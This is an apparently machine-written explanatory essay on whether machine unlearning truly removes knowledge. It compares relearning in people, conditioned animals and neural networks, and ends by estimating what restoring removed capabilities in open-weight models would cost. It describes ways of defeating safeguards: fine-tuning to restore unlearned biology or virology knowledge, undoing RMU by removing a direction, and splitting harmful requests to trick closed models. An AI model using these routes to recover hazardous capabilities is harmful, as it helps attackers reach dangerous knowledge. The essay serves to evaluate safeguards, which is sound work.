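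A more recent experiment shows both the appeal of this idea and how hard it is to demonstrate. In *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations*, Miendlarzewska, Ciucci and colleagues (2018) had 19 people learn which of six places on a screen went with each picture. They offered money for half of the pictures. At first, people remembered 76% of the rewarded places and 55% of the others. Six weeks later, they remembered 21% of each, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

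The participants then studied the same pictures again without reward. After one round, they placed the forgotten pictures that had once carried a reward slightly more accurately than the other forgotten ones. The effect was weak and had disappeared by the next round. Miendlarzewska and colleagues had also selected people who already showed a benefit from reward. Relearning showed a difference that the recall test could not detect, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not have been a difference in memory. Seeing a picture once linked to money may have made people more alert.

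Savings scores can also fail to reflect a memory. If a row is so easy that it takes one reading to learn and one to relearn, the score is 0 no matter how much the person remembered. Murre and Dros found this problem at the beginnings and ends of their rows, which Dros learned so easily that he had little room to improve. An AI experiment could have the same problem if both the unlearned model and its baseline recovered before the first test.

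### Extinguished responses

Extinction is a closer parallel to deliberate unlearning than the forgetting Ebbinghaus studied, because his memories faded by themselves. In extinction, an experimenter gets rid of a response that an animal has learned. The animal first learns that a signal, such as a light, predicts an event, such as a puff of air. The experimenter then presents the signal many times without the puff, until the animal stops responding.

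In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) trained mice to blink at a flash of blue light. A puff of air hit the eye a quarter of a second after the flash ended, and the mice gradually learned to close the eye before the puff. Each daily session had 60 trials. Of the 16 mice, 12 learned to blink in more than half of the trials, which took them between 5 and 12 sessions.

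Nine of these mice then had three sessions with the light alone. By the third, they blinked in no more than 5% of trials. When the air puffs resumed, every mouse was blinking in more than 50% of trials again within one to three sessions. By the second session, their blinks were as strong and as well timed as before extinction. The published ranges are consistent with savings scores of about 40% to 90% for individual mice. A more exact figure would require data for each animal, and counting whole sessions is imprecise when the response can return within one session.

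Siegel and colleagues also gave trained mice a break of one or two weeks. In the first session afterwards, the mice blinked in 41% of trials on average, compared with 73% before the break. Three sessions without air puffs had therefore suppressed the response far more than the break did, yet the response still came back quickly.

Older theories of conditioning treated extinction as unlearning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, presenting the light alone weakens the link between light and puff until it is gone. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this prediction as widely rejected, because an extinguished response can return in several ways:

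| Effect | What brings the response back |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | The passage of time |
| Renewal | A change of surroundings, usually a return to where the animal first learned the response |
| Reinstatement | The air puff by itself, without the light |
| Rapid reacquisition | The light and the air puff together again, in fewer trials than the animal first needed |

Rapid reacquisition is the closest parallel to fine-tuning a model on the forgotten subject, because only it involves teaching the same thing again. In a typical renewal experiment, an animal learns a response in one place, undergoes extinction in another, and responds again on returning to the first. This is more like finding a prompt that gets around the unlearning without changing the weights. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* lists people, rodents and pigeons among the many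 species that show renewal.

Bouton, Maren and McNally, in *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, conclude that extinction depends mainly on new learning that inhibits the response, and little on erasing what the animal learned before. The new learning is tied to the place where extinction happened, which explains renewal, the return of the response in a different place. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* presents the same general view but cites findings that some erasure may also occur.

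A treatment that prevents one kind of relapse may not prevent another. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes experiments in which rats learned to seek alcohol and then underwent extinction. A cue that reminded them of the extinction sessions reduced renewal but did not stop them from seeking alcohol again once it was available. In another experiment, rats with and without extinction responded about equally often overall when the alcohol returned. Similarly, in tests of language models, some safeguards that withstand hostile prompts fail after a little fine-tuning.

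### Fast for another reason, or not fast at all

An animal could also respond quickly the second time because of its general experience rather than its memory of the particular signal. Lattal tested this in *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, using rats that learned to fear a chamber where they had received electric shocks. Frightened rats freeze, so the time a rat spends motionless measures its fear.

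Some of the rats learned to fear a chamber and then underwent extinction there. Others had the same experience in a different chamber, and two more groups spent time in one of the chambers without shocks. Every rat then received a single shock in the first chamber. When Lattal put them back in it, the rats that had learned to fear that chamber froze the most, but the rats shocked earlier in the other chamber also froze more than those with no earlier shocks. The apparent savings therefore came partly from a general sensitivity to shocks and partly from what the rats had learned about that chamber.

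A comparison with untrained animals alone would have made both look like memory. In AI experiments, the equivalent precaution is to use a baseline model given the same kind of training on a different subject. Zhou took a similar precaution in the experiment with invented facts.

Relearning isn't always fast. Lattal cites experiments in which long extinction eliminated the advantage, or even made animals slower to learn than animals new to the signal. For example, researchers have reported that animals relearn a taste aversion slowly after tasting the flavour many times without becoming ill. Lattal had previously found that very long extinction slowed the return of fear in mice.

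In rats, though, 12 extinction sessions had no more effect than two. Lattal suggests that the later sessions added little because the animals had already stopped freezing, so extinction may work only while an animal still shows the response.

An animal with a savings score of zero or less may still have the original memory, along with enough inhibition to cancel out its benefit. Similarly, an unlearned model could relearn as slowly as a never-trained one because its developers made it difficult to train, even though the old knowledge is still in its weights. A low savings score is therefore good evidence that the model resists the fine-tuning the researchers used, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

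### Savings without a lasting memory

Psychologists have often taken savings (faster relearning) as a sign that a lasting memory survives. Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, found a case in which this is wrong. They had 40 people move a cursor to targets by sliding a hand across a tablet. For 80 trials, the cursor moved at an angle of 30 degrees to the hand's direction, and people learned to compensate. The cursor then followed the hand normally until they had stopped compensating, and then the researchers rotated its path by 30 degrees again.

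The participants occasionally had to wait a minute between movements, and some of what they had learned faded during the wait. Hadjiosif and colleagues treated the compensation still present in the next movement as the lasting component of learning, and the amount lost as the short-lived component.

People retained more than their ordinary performance showed. After 40 trials with a normal cursor, their overall compensation had fallen to about 5% of its earlier level, but the lasting component was still at about 25%. Relearning from that point would look fast partly because people still had some of the earlier learning. After 800 normal trials, both measures had returned to their levels before training.

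People still relearned faster than they had first learned, but only the short-lived component built up more quickly, while the lasting component built up more slowly than it had the first time. When Hadjiosif and colleagues tested memory after 24 hours, they found that the lasting component, not the short-lived one, had led to long-term memory. The faster relearning therefore didn't come from a long-term memory of the task. A likely explanation is that people had become quicker to adapt. Earlier experiments had found that people can learn up to three times as fast when their errors are consistent from one trial to the next.

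Similarly, a neural network's earlier training might leave it better prepared to learn a subject without leaving any particular fact in the weights. Savings scores alone can't show whether a network kept the facts or just learns them faster. Deeb and Roger's test can, because it uses facts left out of the retraining, and faster learning couldn't supply a date that the retraining data didn't contain.

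### Languages heard in infancy

Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language completely. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on what remains. Adults born in Korea and raised in Sweden or the Netherlands had no conscious memory of Korean, but they learned to tell certain Korean sounds apart faster than people who had never heard the language. Those raised in Sweden had this advantage only with sounds, and they did worse than other Swedish speakers at judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical.

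Researchers can't easily tell from people alone why the sounds persist. Infants' brains may be unusually receptive for a limited period, or early learning may persist in any system that builds later learning on top of it. Plantinga and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with speech-recognition models, whose capacity to learn doesn't change with age. The models had 109 million weights, with twelve layers that processed the sound and six that turned the result into text.

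To imitate adoption, the researchers trained a model on one language for up to 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to another, using English, French and German. In the main example, the model learned German and then French. To test how much German the sound-processing layers still supported, the researchers connected those layers to the text-producing layers saved before the switch. After 4,000 updates on French, the combined model correctly predicted the next piece of a German word 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the input was scrambled, so by this test the German was gone. The model eventually became as good at French as one trained only on French.

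Plantinga and colleagues then taught the models German. The model that had heard German before reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model, and in 12.8% fewer than a model that had started with English. Starting with English therefore saved less than 2% of the steps compared with the French-only model, so nearly all of the advantage came from having heard German in particular.

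The adopted models' advantage over the French-only models lay mostly in the earliest layers, which handle basic features of sound. When the researchers exchanged groups of layers between the two kinds of model, swapping the first four reduced the advantage the most. Similarities to a German model also remained mainly in those layers, and stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French. On average, the trace of German was strongest when the initial German training lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and it slowly weakened with more German training than that.

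The experiment shows that a network can seem to have lost a language while keeping something that helps it relearn. It doesn't show that the same happens in infants, and Plantinga and colleagues don't rule out a role for biological development. The experiment is also of limited relevance to dangerous knowledge. The surviving trace concerned sounds, which a French speaker needs too. Facts about a virus are more specific, and a model may be less likely to keep them while learning something else.

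### Comparing the numbers

Rathi and Radford's results gave RMU a savings score of 33%, 67% or 92%, depending on which filtered model serves as the baseline. If that model needs *k* times as many tokens as the RMU model, then

Q = 1 − 1/k

The scores differ so much because *k* ranges from 1.5 to 13. The table sets them beside the others.

| Learner and material | How it was lost | Unit of effort | Savings |
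|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus, syllables | 20 minutes' delay | Seconds | 58% |
| Ebbinghaus, syllables | 31 days' delay | Seconds | 21% |
| Mice, blinking at a light | Three extinction sessions | Sessions | About 40–90% |
| Speech model, German | Training on French | Steps | 14% |
| Language model, invented facts (Zhou) | Training on other facts | Updates | About 18% |
| Language model, medicine (Rathi and Radford) | Unlearning with RMU | Tokens | 33%, 67% or 92% |
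| Language model, biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Unlearning with RMU | Steps | 86% |

The comparison gives fairly good support to the general conclusion that poor performance on a test is weak evidence that nothing remains. People who can't recite a list, mice that no longer blink on cue and models that score near chance can all have a head start when they relearn the material.

Deliberate suppression may also leave more of the original learning intact than ordinary forgetting does. The two models that lost something while learning other material had savings of 14% and 18%, lower than any of the scores for RMU, while the mice whose response was extinguished are near the top of the table. This would make sense if extinction and RMU both mainly add something that blocks the old response. But none of these experiments compared suppression with ordinary forgetting in the same learner and on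 the same material, so the difference could easily be due to the tasks.

The scores are hard to compare mainly because of the baseline. Ebbinghaus compared relearning with his own first attempt, and the mouse figures are calculated the same way. For a language model, this method can show savings on a subject the model never studied. The original training data in Shilov and colleagues' experiment contained about 138 million tokens of biology, and the RMU model recovered after 13 million, so its score would be 91%. A model trained without biology or related subjects needed 92 million tokens to reach the same level. It would score 33% because it already knew English and much else. Using a model never trained on the subject as the baseline avoids this error, but then the score no longer measures quite the same thing as Ebbinghaus's.

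Models also differ from people and animals in how time affects them. Any human savings score depends on the delay before relearning, and an extinguished response may return after a few weeks without further training. A model's weights don't change while they sit on a disk, so it has no spontaneous recovery, and no forgetting curve unless someone keeps training it.

Extinction also only partly matches unlearning. In extinction, the experimenter leaves out the air puff, and the animal learns that the light no longer predicts it. RMU resembles extinction in that it leaves much of the original network intact, but gradient ascent trains a model against the right answer. Pruning deletes parts of the network, which is closer to a brain injury than to extinction.

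Finally, the learners had to reach different standards. Ebbinghaus had to recite a row perfectly, a mouse had to blink in half the trials, and the speech model had to predict 70% of word pieces. Networks don't learn at a steady rate, so a stricter or looser target would have changed their scores.

A percentage also doesn't show how much effort relearning takes. The model that Shilov and colleagues trained with selective gradient masking had a savings score of zero, but it relearned biology with less than a dollar's worth of chip time.

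## Why is relearning so cheap?

Relearning often takes little training because suppressing a subject mostly changes something that its facts have in common, so retraining on a few facts brings back many others. Part of this advantage would remain even if the facts were gone, because a model with good general abilities learns most new subjects quickly. Researchers first saw retraining on some associations bring back others in the 1980s, in networks with about 2,000 weights.

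### Early network models

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings to produce the second string of each pair when given the first. They then taught it five new pairs without practising the old ones, which made its answers on the old pairs worse. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 improved almost as much at first. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten pairs and tested the other 90. Because the pairs were random, none contained information about another.

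Each pair depends on many weights, which it shares with other pairs, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting an out-of-focus camera. One blurred photograph of a familiar scene is enough to work out the correction, which also sharpens photographs of other scenes.

For a simpler network with no middle layer, they calculated how large the effect should be. On average, a small amount of retraining on one random pair improves another pair a quarter as much as retraining on that other pair directly. These improvements add up. If the network retrains on *k* pairs, the improvement in an untouched pair, as a share of the improvement in a retrained one, is

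0.25k / (1 + 0.25(k − 1))

This gives 94% for 50 pairs and 77% for ten. The figures apply only to the start of retraining, and the benefit to the untouched pairs shrinks as retraining continues.

Harvey and Stone's *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996) showed that a network with imperfect recall of one set of associations usually also improves on it, at least briefly, while learning an unrelated set. They used the same kind of network and the same number of pairs as Hinton and Plaut. They again disturbed the weights by teaching the network five new pairs, then trained it on five more new pairs. After one pass, recall of the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63%). After the fifth pass, fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement. When Harvey and Stone disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 65% of runs improved, and most still showed an improvement after 50 passes.

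The reason is geometrical. Think of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Forgetting moves the point a distance *r* away from the original weights, and the new task pulls it towards a target at distance *d* from them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. After the point has gone a fraction *t* of the way to the target, Pythagoras's theorem gives

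distance² ≈ (1 − t)²r² + t²d²

If r is 7 and d is 14, the distance from the original weights falls from 7 to about 6.3 over the first fifth of the path, returns to 7 at two-fifths, and then keeps growing. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, which is probably why the effect was weaker than this argument implies.

Neither experiment fully rules out the possibility that retraining on some items could improve others simply because the items are alike. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) therefore distinguishes recovery, which depends on the network having learned the items before, from generalisation, which doesn't. Atkins and Murre found recovery without any generalisation in networks with a middle layer. When they varied the conditions of learning, the amount of recovery rose and fell with how far the weights moved back towards their old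 values.

### A linear example

A network with four weights is enough to show how this works. Its output is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The first input is 1 for every fact. Each of the three facts also has its own input, which is 1 for that fact and 0 for the others. With weights of 1, 4, 2 and 7, the network outputs 1 + 4 = 5 for the first fact, 1 + 2 = 3 for the second and 1 + 7 = 8 for the third.

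Suppose a developer hides all three facts by lowering the shared weight by 4. Someone then retrains the network on the first fact alone. The network's answer starts 4 too low, and gradient descent splits the correction equally between the two weights involved, adding 2 to each.

| Stage | Weights | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 4, 2, 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| After hiding | −3, 4, 2, 7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
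| After retraining on fact 1 | −1, 6, 2, 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The retraining data contained nothing about facts 2 and 3, yet their errors fell from 4 to 2. Retraining on facts 1 and 2 together would reduce the error on fact 3 to about 1.3. In a larger network of the same kind, retraining on *k* facts leaves 1/(k + 1) of the error on each of the other hidden facts. Retraining on ten facts would therefore remove 91% of the error on each of the others, however many facts the developer had hidden.

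More generally, let xᵢ be the list of inputs for fact i and eᵢ the amount by which its answer is too low. Retraining on fact i until its answer is right changes the answer for fact j by

eᵢ · (xᵢ·xⱼ) / (xᵢ·xᵢ)

The fraction measures how much the inputs for the two facts overlap, and in the example it is 1/2. If the facts have no inputs in common, it is 0, and retraining on one does not help the model relearn the other.

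Retraining on one fact helps restore the others only if the facts share weights and the removal damaged them in the same way, so that their errors point in the same direction. Suppose the developer leaves the shared weight at 1, lowers fact 1's own weight from 4 to 0 and raises fact 2's from 2 to 6. The answers are now 1, 7 and 8. Retraining on fact 1 adds 2 to its own weight and 2 to the shared weight, so the answers become 5, 9 and 10. Fact 2's answer goes from 4 too high to 6 too high, and fact 3's, which had been right, is now 2 too high.

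In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved a general version of this for linear networks. If random noise in the weights causes the forgetting, relearning some associations is more likely than not to improve performance on the rest, and the probability approaches 1 as the network and the number of associations grow together. In a network with 100 weights that has learned 100 associations, relearning 90 of them removes 90% of the average error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights, it removes only 9%, because the spare weights give the network many ways to fit the 90 without correcting the other ten.

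Recovery also depends on how the network forgets. A second proof, in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), assumes that all the weights shrink towards zero by the same proportion. Relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. Both proofs cover only linear networks, but they show that fast recovery isn't inevitable even when a network stores everything in the same weights.

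### The wrapper account

The early models explain how old knowledge can return, but not why so much of it survives fine-tuning in a modern network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and barely changes the ability itself.

They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always had one more b than a. This allowed a shortcut, which was to count the a's and add one. If f(x) is the number of a's in a string, the fine-tuned model could answer

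g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

Here f is the old ability and g is the wrapper. The model's answers suggested that it could no longer count a's. But when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and a simple classifier could read the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Deleting neurons usually makes a network lose abilities, so an ability that returns after deletion must have still been intact.

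Jain and colleagues also retrained the model to count a's. It reached perfect accuracy after 100 to 1,000 updates if its original training had included plenty of practice with the letter b, and after about 3,000 if it hadn't. A model that learned to count b's first and was then trained on a's needed 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate. Against that baseline, the savings score ranges from 0.33 to 0.98.

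A second experiment used small language models that wrote children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same training to a model whose earlier training data had no stories with twists. The table compares this baseline with one fine-tuned model that began at the same level.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
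|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The head start in how often the models wrote twists is clear after 30 updates but gone by 3,000. The baseline never predicted such stories as accurately as the fine-tuned models did, though. The percentages are also rough. Another fine-tuned model went from 88% to 50% and then to 75%, which looks more like chance than learning and forgetting.

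The wrapper account fits safety training well, but it's less certain for unlearning methods that train a model much more aggressively. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate could change the model's underlying computation, particularly when the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut.

### Lost access and slow erosion

Fine-tuning can also hide old facts by accident. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) showed that one reversible process hides many facts at once, while a second, slower process damages each fact separately.

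Researchers trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each kind of question, such as a person's home town, half of the possible answers were reserved for group A and the other half for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed early, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data never mentioned group A, so the recovery must have come from facts the model still stored.

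In the first steps, the model learns what the new facts have in common, namely that the answer is in group B's half. Questions about home towns all have the same form, so this lesson changes the model's internal activity for every one of them, including those about group A. To a first approximation, the activity h for an old question changes at the rate

dh/dt = −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

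where α measures how similar the questions are. This is the shared weight of the linear example again. All the old facts move together and keep their positions relative to one another. In a simplified version of the network, even at the lowest point of the collapse, most facts about group A still had the right answer ranked first among the answers in group A's half.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales a network's activity to a fixed size. The simplified network never recovered without it. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the parts of the activity that distinguish one fact from another. This shrinking helps at first, while the model's predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift becomes a hindrance, and further training removes it.

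To test whether the shared shift causes the collapse, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's outputs. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they fine-tuned the model on people whose answers came from both halves, there was a steady loss but no sudden collapse.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open-weight model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had learned earlier. When the new facts were random answers about invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply and then partly recovered. It never recovered by itself when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful and training did not reverse it.

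But even those facts had mostly survived the training on products, although they looked erased from the test scores alone. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

This was ordinary fine-tuning on one pretrained model, not deliberate unlearning, but it suggests why RMU is so easy to undo. RMU is designed to push the activity for a whole subject towards one point, which is close to a shared shift. Łucki and colleagues reversed much of it by removing one direction at each layer. Erosion would be more useful to a developer, but it is slow and harder to confine to one subject.

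### Forgotten images that return without practice

The clearest evidence that unlearning leaves recoverable traces comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on only the retained images raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%.

The experiment used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that category, chosen because they were atypical. A network can usually recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane without having trained on it, so accuracy on typical pictures is a poor measure of forgetting. Atypical pictures are hard to classify unless the network has trained on them.

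Siddiqui and colleagues applied a range of unlearning methods for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned each network for ten more. Three methods did especially badly. The first gives the forgotten images random labels. The second, SCRUB, trains the network's outputs on those images away from the original outputs. The third, circuit breaking, does the same to the network's internal activity. All three lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to roughly the right level, but fine-tuning on the retained images raised it to nearly 100%.

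A network retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures stayed at about 50% accuracy on them after the same fine-tuning. The recovery therefore couldn't have come from the retained images alone and must have depended on the earlier training. The gap was wider when the forget set consisted of 500 atypical images from all ten categories. The retrained network's accuracy then stayed very low, while many of the unlearned networks again approached 100%.

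Fine-tuning on new images of the same kinds was less effective than fine-tuning on the retained images. This fits the explanation from the early models, since images that the network has already fitted should pull its weights back towards their old values more strongly than new images do. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, added no protection. A simple privacy test, which predicts from a network's errors whether it trained on a particular image, also gave no warning. For SCRUB, the test was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

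### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable networks had not moved far enough from where they started. They measured the distance in weight space between the original network P and the unlearned network U as

distance = √(Σᵢ (θᵢᵁ − θᵢᴾ)²)

where θᵢ is the i-th weight. Changing 11 million weights by 0.001 each gives a distance of about 3.3, and changing them by 0.02 gives about 66.

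Their other measure was linear mode connectivity. It uses a series of networks that blend the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θᴾ + t·θᵁ

with t going from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the original network and the one retrained from scratch, but none between the original and the SCRUB network. In this sense, SCRUB had only moved the network to another spot in the same valley.

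How far a method moved the weights predicted resistance to fine-tuning better than the size of the barrier did. Methods that moved the weights further were generally more resistant, and the three that failed so badly had moved them very little. One method trains the network specifically to create a barrier. It produced a large one, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and gave less protection than methods that increased the distance.

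Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried increasing the distance. One of their methods adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retained images. The table compares it with an older method, which trains on the retained images while steadily shrinking the weights.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten images, after unlearning | Forgotten images, after fine-tuning on retained images | New images, after fine-tuning |
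|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Shrinking | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Noise gave substantial protection after a single pass, while shrinking needed 100. But the networks treated with noise were about 3 percentage points worse at recognising new images, and the most resistant methods in the study generally had the lowest accuracy. The success of shrinking after 100 passes is roughly what one would expect from Stone and Jupp's second proof, although these networks are far from linear.

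The link between distance and resistance has exceptions. A method that directly maximises the distance worked well on ResNet-18 but lost its resistance on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the settings from the smaller network and suspect that this caused the failure. The barrier method, which was weak on the first set of photographs, did much better on a set with 100 categories.

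A large distance also doesn't prove that a capability is gone. In the toy model a·b·x described earlier, moving from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 covers a distance of about 9 without changing any of the model's answers, and it makes the model learn faster. A developer who tried only to maximise distance could end up making a similarly useless change. Distance is therefore more useful for spotting methods that have barely changed a network than for certifying that a method which changed it a lot has removed the capability.

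### Three sources of cheap relearning

A model that relearns a subject quickly may still have the facts. It may have lost the facts but kept features that the subject uses, such as its vocabulary and the concepts that connect the facts. Or it may have nothing specific to the subject and just be good at learning. All three produce a steep relearning curve, so telling them apart takes different experiments.

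Deeb and Roger's test detects facts that survived in the model, because its retraining data can't supply the answers. Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by editing the weights, which is also evidence that the facts survived, because the edit added no information about them.

The image experiment shows that something specific to the forgotten pictures survived, but less clearly what it was. Unlike a date, "aeroplane" isn't an arbitrary answer, so a network might have kept features it learned from unusual aeroplanes, such as an odd wing shape, and used them to recognise the pictures again without having stored each picture's label separately.

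To isolate the effect of surviving features, researchers could invent new facts about the removed subject and teach them to the unlearned model and a never-trained baseline. Neither model could have stored these facts before, so if the unlearned model learned them faster, the cause would have to be surviving features or some other advantage in learning the subject. A third model, unlearned on a different subject, would show whether the unlearning procedure itself had changed how fast the model learns. The experiment with speech models that relearned German comes close to this design, because their advantage lay mainly in the early layers that handle sound, and starting with English gave almost none of it. Features can also help after pruning, when neurons that responded to related words start to represent a deleted concept.

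General ability shows up in the never-trained baseline itself. Let N be the number of tokens needed to reach a chosen level. The total saving then has two parts:

N(untrained network) − N(unlearned model) = [N(untrained network) − N(baseline)] + [N(baseline) − N(unlearned model)]

The first bracket is the contribution of general ability, and the second is the combined contribution of surviving facts and features. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, general ability saved about 46 million of the original 138 million tokens, and the facts and features that survived RMU saved another 79 million. This split is approximate, because the original training may have used more biology text than necessary, and a baseline may have learned some relevant features from related subjects.

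Perfect removal would eliminate only the second part. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal places no limit on how fast the model learns the answer from a document. A model that met the definition could still read English, follow an explanation and connect a new fact with others it has learned. The retain set exists to protect these abilities, so a developer can't remove them without making the model worse for everyone. Jain and colleagues' baseline had never been trained on a story with a twist, yet after 3,000 updates 81% of its stories had one, because it could already write the rest of the story.

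## What recovery cost would make removal a useful safeguard?

Removing a dangerous ability from an open-weight model stops an attacker only if they can afford neither to restore it nor to get the same help another way. In the most expensive cases researchers have measured, teaching a model what its developer filtered out took less than $100 of chip time, which would not stop anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model. Restoring a much larger model might cost from about $20,000 to over $1 million, but only one person would have to pay, because they could post the restored weights for everyone else.

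### The cost test

Let R be the full cost of relearning, A the cost of the cheapest other way to get equally useful help, and B the most that a particular actor can spend. Without removal, the actor pays only to run the model. With it, they also pay R or A, whichever is smaller. Removal therefore stops them only if

min(R, A) > B

Suppose relearning costs $180,000 and the actor has $20,000. If the next best way to get the capability costs $300,000, removal stops them. If that alternative costs $5,000, they will use it, and raising the cost of relearning to $10 million would make no difference. An actor with $200,000 can pay for relearning, although the expense and delay might still deter them.

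R includes the computation, data, skill and time that relearning takes, and the risk of getting caught. An actor can trade some of these against each other. For example, fine-tuning that takes 45,000 chip-hours would last 19 days on 100 chips and about two days on 1,000, but someone who rents 1,000 chips is more likely to attract the cloud company's attention. The largest run in Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments took at most 20 chip-hours, which would look like an ordinary small job.

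An attacker's easiest alternative to relearning a removed capability is often to use another open model. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If one developer removes its model's knowledge of virology and an equally strong open model still has that knowledge, an attacker will use the other model. Removal is therefore most useful in the open model that is strongest on a subject, or when several developers remove the same capability.

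An attacker can also paste the right document into the prompt, if they have it, or try to trick a closed model into helping, perhaps by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Training a new model from scratch is usually the most expensive route, but the richest actors may be able to afford it, which limits how much protection removal can give against them. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, $10 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 130 times what O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain each of their filtered models.

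### What might a larger model cost to restore?

When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore biology to their filtered models, the fine-tuning used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. If the same share were enough for a model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations, restoring it would take

0.00055 × 10²⁶ = 5.5 × 10²² operations

or 55,000 exaFLOPs. That is about 45,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $180,000. Pretraining the model would cost $330 million at the same prices.

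This is a very long extrapolation, to a model with more than 4,000 times the pretraining computation of the ones O'Brien and colleagues tested. Even after fine-tuning, their filtered models performed worse than an unfiltered model given the same training, so 0.055% may not be enough for full recovery. Studies that tested models of several sizes also found conflicting results on whether the share falls or rises as models grow. The table shows how much this matters. The figures in its last column assume that better methods cut the computation needed for fine-tuning sixfold every year.

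| Assumption | Share of pretraining | Cost now | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery always takes about a billion tokens | 0.0055% | $18,000 | $84 |
| The share stays as in O'Brien and colleagues' runs | 0.055% | $180,000 | $840 |
| The share stays as in the largest protein model | 0.25–0.42% | $830,000–1.4 million | $3,800–6,400 |

The first row assumes a model with about 900 billion weights, pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, or 18 trillion tokens. That row fits Rathi and Radford's finding that larger models need a smaller share. The last row uses the highest share that Maiwald and colleagues measured, and the cost would be higher if the share kept rising with model size.

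The developer can't recall the weights, so the safeguard has to last for as long as the model is worth restoring. If restoration costs C at release, it costs C/6ᵗ after t years, or C/216 after three years. For restoration to still cost $100,000 after three years, it would have to cost about $22 million at release.

Fine-tuning probably gains less than sixfold a year, because some of the progress in training AI models comes from better network designs, which don't help someone restoring a model whose design is already fixed. Falling chip prices, however, would lower the cost further. Faster progress would also produce stronger open models, and an attacker might then have no reason to restore the old one.

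The middle row also requires a lot of text. If the model trained on 18 trillion tokens, 0.055% is about 10 billion. O'Brien and colleagues used papers containing only about 150 million tokens, so an attacker would have to find 65 times as much material or train on the same papers 66 times. Each repetition would probably teach the model less. A large model may therefore need far fewer tokens than the middle row assumes, or a shortage of good text may stop the attacker before the price of chips does.

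### Whom would the cost stop?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users run models without modifying them. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can fine-tune all of a large model's weights. Well-resourced actors have money, chips and private data comparable to a model developer's. A state with a serious weapons programme belongs in the last group.

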